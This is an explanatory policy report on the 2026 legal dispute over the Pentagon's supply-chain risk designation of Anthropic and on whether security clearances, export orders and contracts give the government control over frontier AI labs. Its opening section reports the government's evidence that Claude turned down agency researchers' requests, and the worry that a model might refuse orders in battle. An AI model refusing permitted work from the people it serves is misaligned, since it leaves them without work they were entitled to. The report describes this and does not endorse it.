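On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude risky suppliers and subcontractors. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the act doesn't require a hostile motive. The majority accepted the government's evidence that Claude had turned down requests from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had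 objected under its terms of use to a possible operation. The dissenting judge thought the act did require malice.

The government's best argument is that soldiers can't depend on a tool that might refuse an order during a battle. Its evidence of a wider danger was weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost any company that supplies and maintains software is in a similar position, so the ruling could apply well beyond AI. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling for this reason.

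The ruling also explains why a subsidiary wouldn't free a lab to set its own terms. A subsidiary could sell to the Pentagon on looser terms than its parent offers everyone else, but if it sold on strict terms, the same statute would apply to it, and the parent would still have trained the model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials wrote in support of the company that the ruling would let administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

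The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court doesn't seem to have decided by early December.

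In the meantime, the FASCSA designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep looking for direct and indirect uses of Claude in their government work and check carefully what they certify to customers.

### Leaving defence work

Under the clearance rules, a lab can give up its clearance and stop bidding for classified contracts. It must still account for any classified material it holds, and its former cleared staff must keep classified information secret for life.

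Leaving can still take a long time, because the customer has to replace the model. The President gave agencies six months to stop using Claude. In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). On 11 September it was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

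In that case the Pentagon wanted to leave. If Lab X wanted to leave and the Pentagon objected, a clause based on section 2(c) could prevent the lab from switching off the model before a replacement was ready. Before it signs, the lab should therefore agree on a notice period and on whether it must keep supplying updates and safety staff until that period ends. A cleared subsidiary would make leaving simpler, because the lab could close or sell it without changing the rest of the company.

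The Defense Production Act could make leaving even harder. It lets the President require companies to give priority to orders needed for national defence. Anthropic said in February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to force the removal of Claude's safeguards. The government could use the act on a company that has no clearance, but whether it could force a company to retrain a model is untested.

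A lab that stops working with the Pentagon may also find it hard to return. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's return was not up for discussion. In November he told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, and complained that its terms ban weapons development and battlefield management. Those bans are broader than the two exceptions Anthropic had asked for, so he may have been describing its usage policy for the public.

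### Clearances, contracts and export orders as pressure

Suspending a clearance does the least damage to a frontier lab, because the lab loses only its classified work. The government has wide discretion to suspend clearances. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court said that no one has a right to a security clearance, and judges rarely second-guess these decisions.

In April 2025, the President used this power to order the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm where Chris Krebs was an executive. Krebs, a former official, had contradicted the President about the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected little effect on its business, but Krebs resigned about a week later, apparently because of the order.

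Officials don't seem to have done the same to Anthropic, which still had its facility clearance in August despite a much more bitter dispute.

A large lab also loses little money directly when its government contracts end. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the $18 billion or more in revenue it reportedly expected for 2026 at the time. The designation does more harm because it affects other companies' choices. A contractor that uses Claude in a product for the Pentagon must remove it, and some will avoid Claude elsewhere to be safe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

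However, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, Harris and Cho found that public use of Claude surged as contractors grew more cautious. The designation didn't destroy Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to CNBC.

An export order is much more powerful because it can stop a lab's commercial sales. In June, one letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer within hours. The Commerce Department can send such a letter to a lab with no clearance, government contract or foreign investors.

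Stan reports that when The Information asked Michael in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of technology, and added that the executive branch had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. If there were a real issue, he said, "I think you can count on this administration, this president to act with urgency."

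His remark deserves some weight because he is a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force and is responsible for its relations with the labs. But the remark isn't written policy, and Commerce, not the Pentagon, issues export orders. The encryption example also supports him less than it seems to, since the government loosened those limits while it was still fighting Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit.

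A lab could argue in court that an export order was punishment for its opinions, as Anthropic successfully argued about one of its designations. The lab would need evidence of that motive, and officials could point to a real security flaw. Such a flaw was behind the June order, though Anthropic thought the flaw was minor.

### The argument that clearance leads to state control

Some writers expect the government to take control of frontier labs gradually, without buying them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project to build human-level AI would exist by 2027 or 2028. He suggested it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and he mostly welcomed it because "no startup can handle superintelligence". The same year, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence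 Analysis, a research group, used the term "soft nationalization" for government control that grows gradually but stops short of ownership.

A RUSI article makes a more critical version of the argument, describing a "securitisation" of frontier AI in which questions about who may use a model move from ordinary politics to a small circle of security officials. Each lab then negotiates alone, and one that officials have just called a supply chain risk can hardly refuse a further request. Labs may also agree for commercial reasons, since being a trusted partner can win them business. The article warns that governments can also order labs to provide what they offer voluntarily.

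None of these authors seems to claim that a facility clearance leads to state control by itself. RUSI's article is about access to models. Still, it isn't difficult to see how a clearance could contribute:

1. The government vets the lab's leaders and can reject them.
2. The cleared leaders learn things that they can't tell most of the board.
3. The lab hires former officials to win and manage government work. OpenAI's lead for national security initiatives, for example, used to be deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.
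4. Investors come to expect the revenue, so the lab finds it harder to refuse new military uses.

The usual reply is that thousands of companies already accept these limits and remain private. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and their owners still appoint managers, set prices and sell to other customers. Outright seizure also faces a legal obstacle. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had needed authorization from Congress to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

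Large cloud companies are a closer comparison, because they serve both the general public and agencies that do secret work. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years. Amazon's cloud business alone brought in more than $100 billion in 2024. These companies run classified work in separate data centres with cleared staff, and most of their engineers never encounter it.

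Staying private doesn't guarantee independence. SpaceX earns about a fifth of its revenue from the US government. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), the company warns in its filing that a worse relationship with the Trump administration could hurt that business, and that looking too close to the military could put off foreign customers.

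The government can also depend on the contractor. During a public quarrel in June 2025, the President threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its contracts. NASA's lack of an easy replacement for the spacecraft probably protected SpaceX more than any rule did.

### When the ordinary pattern would fail

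Other contractors would be a poor guide to AI labs if the government had unusual power over labs, or an unusual reason to use it. The table compares a large cloud company with a frontier lab on four points that could create such a difference.

| Condition for the pattern to fail | Large cloud company | Frontier lab in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It can't separate government work from commercial work | Mostly false | Partly true, because both use much the same model |
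| One order can stop its commercial sales | Mostly false | True for Anthropic in June |
| It depends on government revenue | False | False for Anthropic |
| The government can't replace it | Mostly false | False at present |

The second condition is the most worrying. Officials could hardly ban Amazon's foreign customers from its whole cloud because of a flaw in one service, but a lab's business may depend on one or two models. Commerce lifted the June order after 18 days, which is some reassurance. But Anthropic made promises to officials when the order ended, and it now seems to need their agreement before it adds a Mythos customer, a loss of control unrelated to its clearance.

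A lab can separate some parts of its government work more easily than others. Hosting a copy of Claude on GovCloud is no harder than hosting other software there. Separation is harder when the government objects to how a model behaves, because the lab's main research team does the training that shapes that behaviour. A lab could train a separate military version, but it would have to decide how much of its best research to put into a product it might not want to make.

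Revenue is the weakest part of the case for state control. A lab that earns 1% of its income from the Pentagon can afford to lose that money, as Anthropic did. This would change if a lab came to rely on the government for something other than money, such as computing power or approval to release each new model.

The fourth condition would matter most if it became true. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. The Pentagon could therefore drop Anthropic and buy from its rivals, and NSPM-11 encourages using models from multiple vendors. A lab that moved far ahead of the others could bargain harder, as SpaceX can. But officials would also have a much stronger reason to compel that lab, because dropping it would leave the military with worse models than a rival country might have.

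On the evidence so far, the ordinary pattern holds for ownership and most daily decisions, but it is already failing for the release of the most capable models. Refusing a clearance wouldn't protect a lab from losing control over those releases. The lab would avoid vetting of its leaders and contracts with no-disable clauses, but it would still be subject to export letters, CFIUS reviews and visa decisions.

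A lab would lose much more control over itself if officials combined these powers, for example by lifting an export order only after the lab accepted the Pentagon's terms of use. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Anthropic still refuses the military uses that started the dispute.
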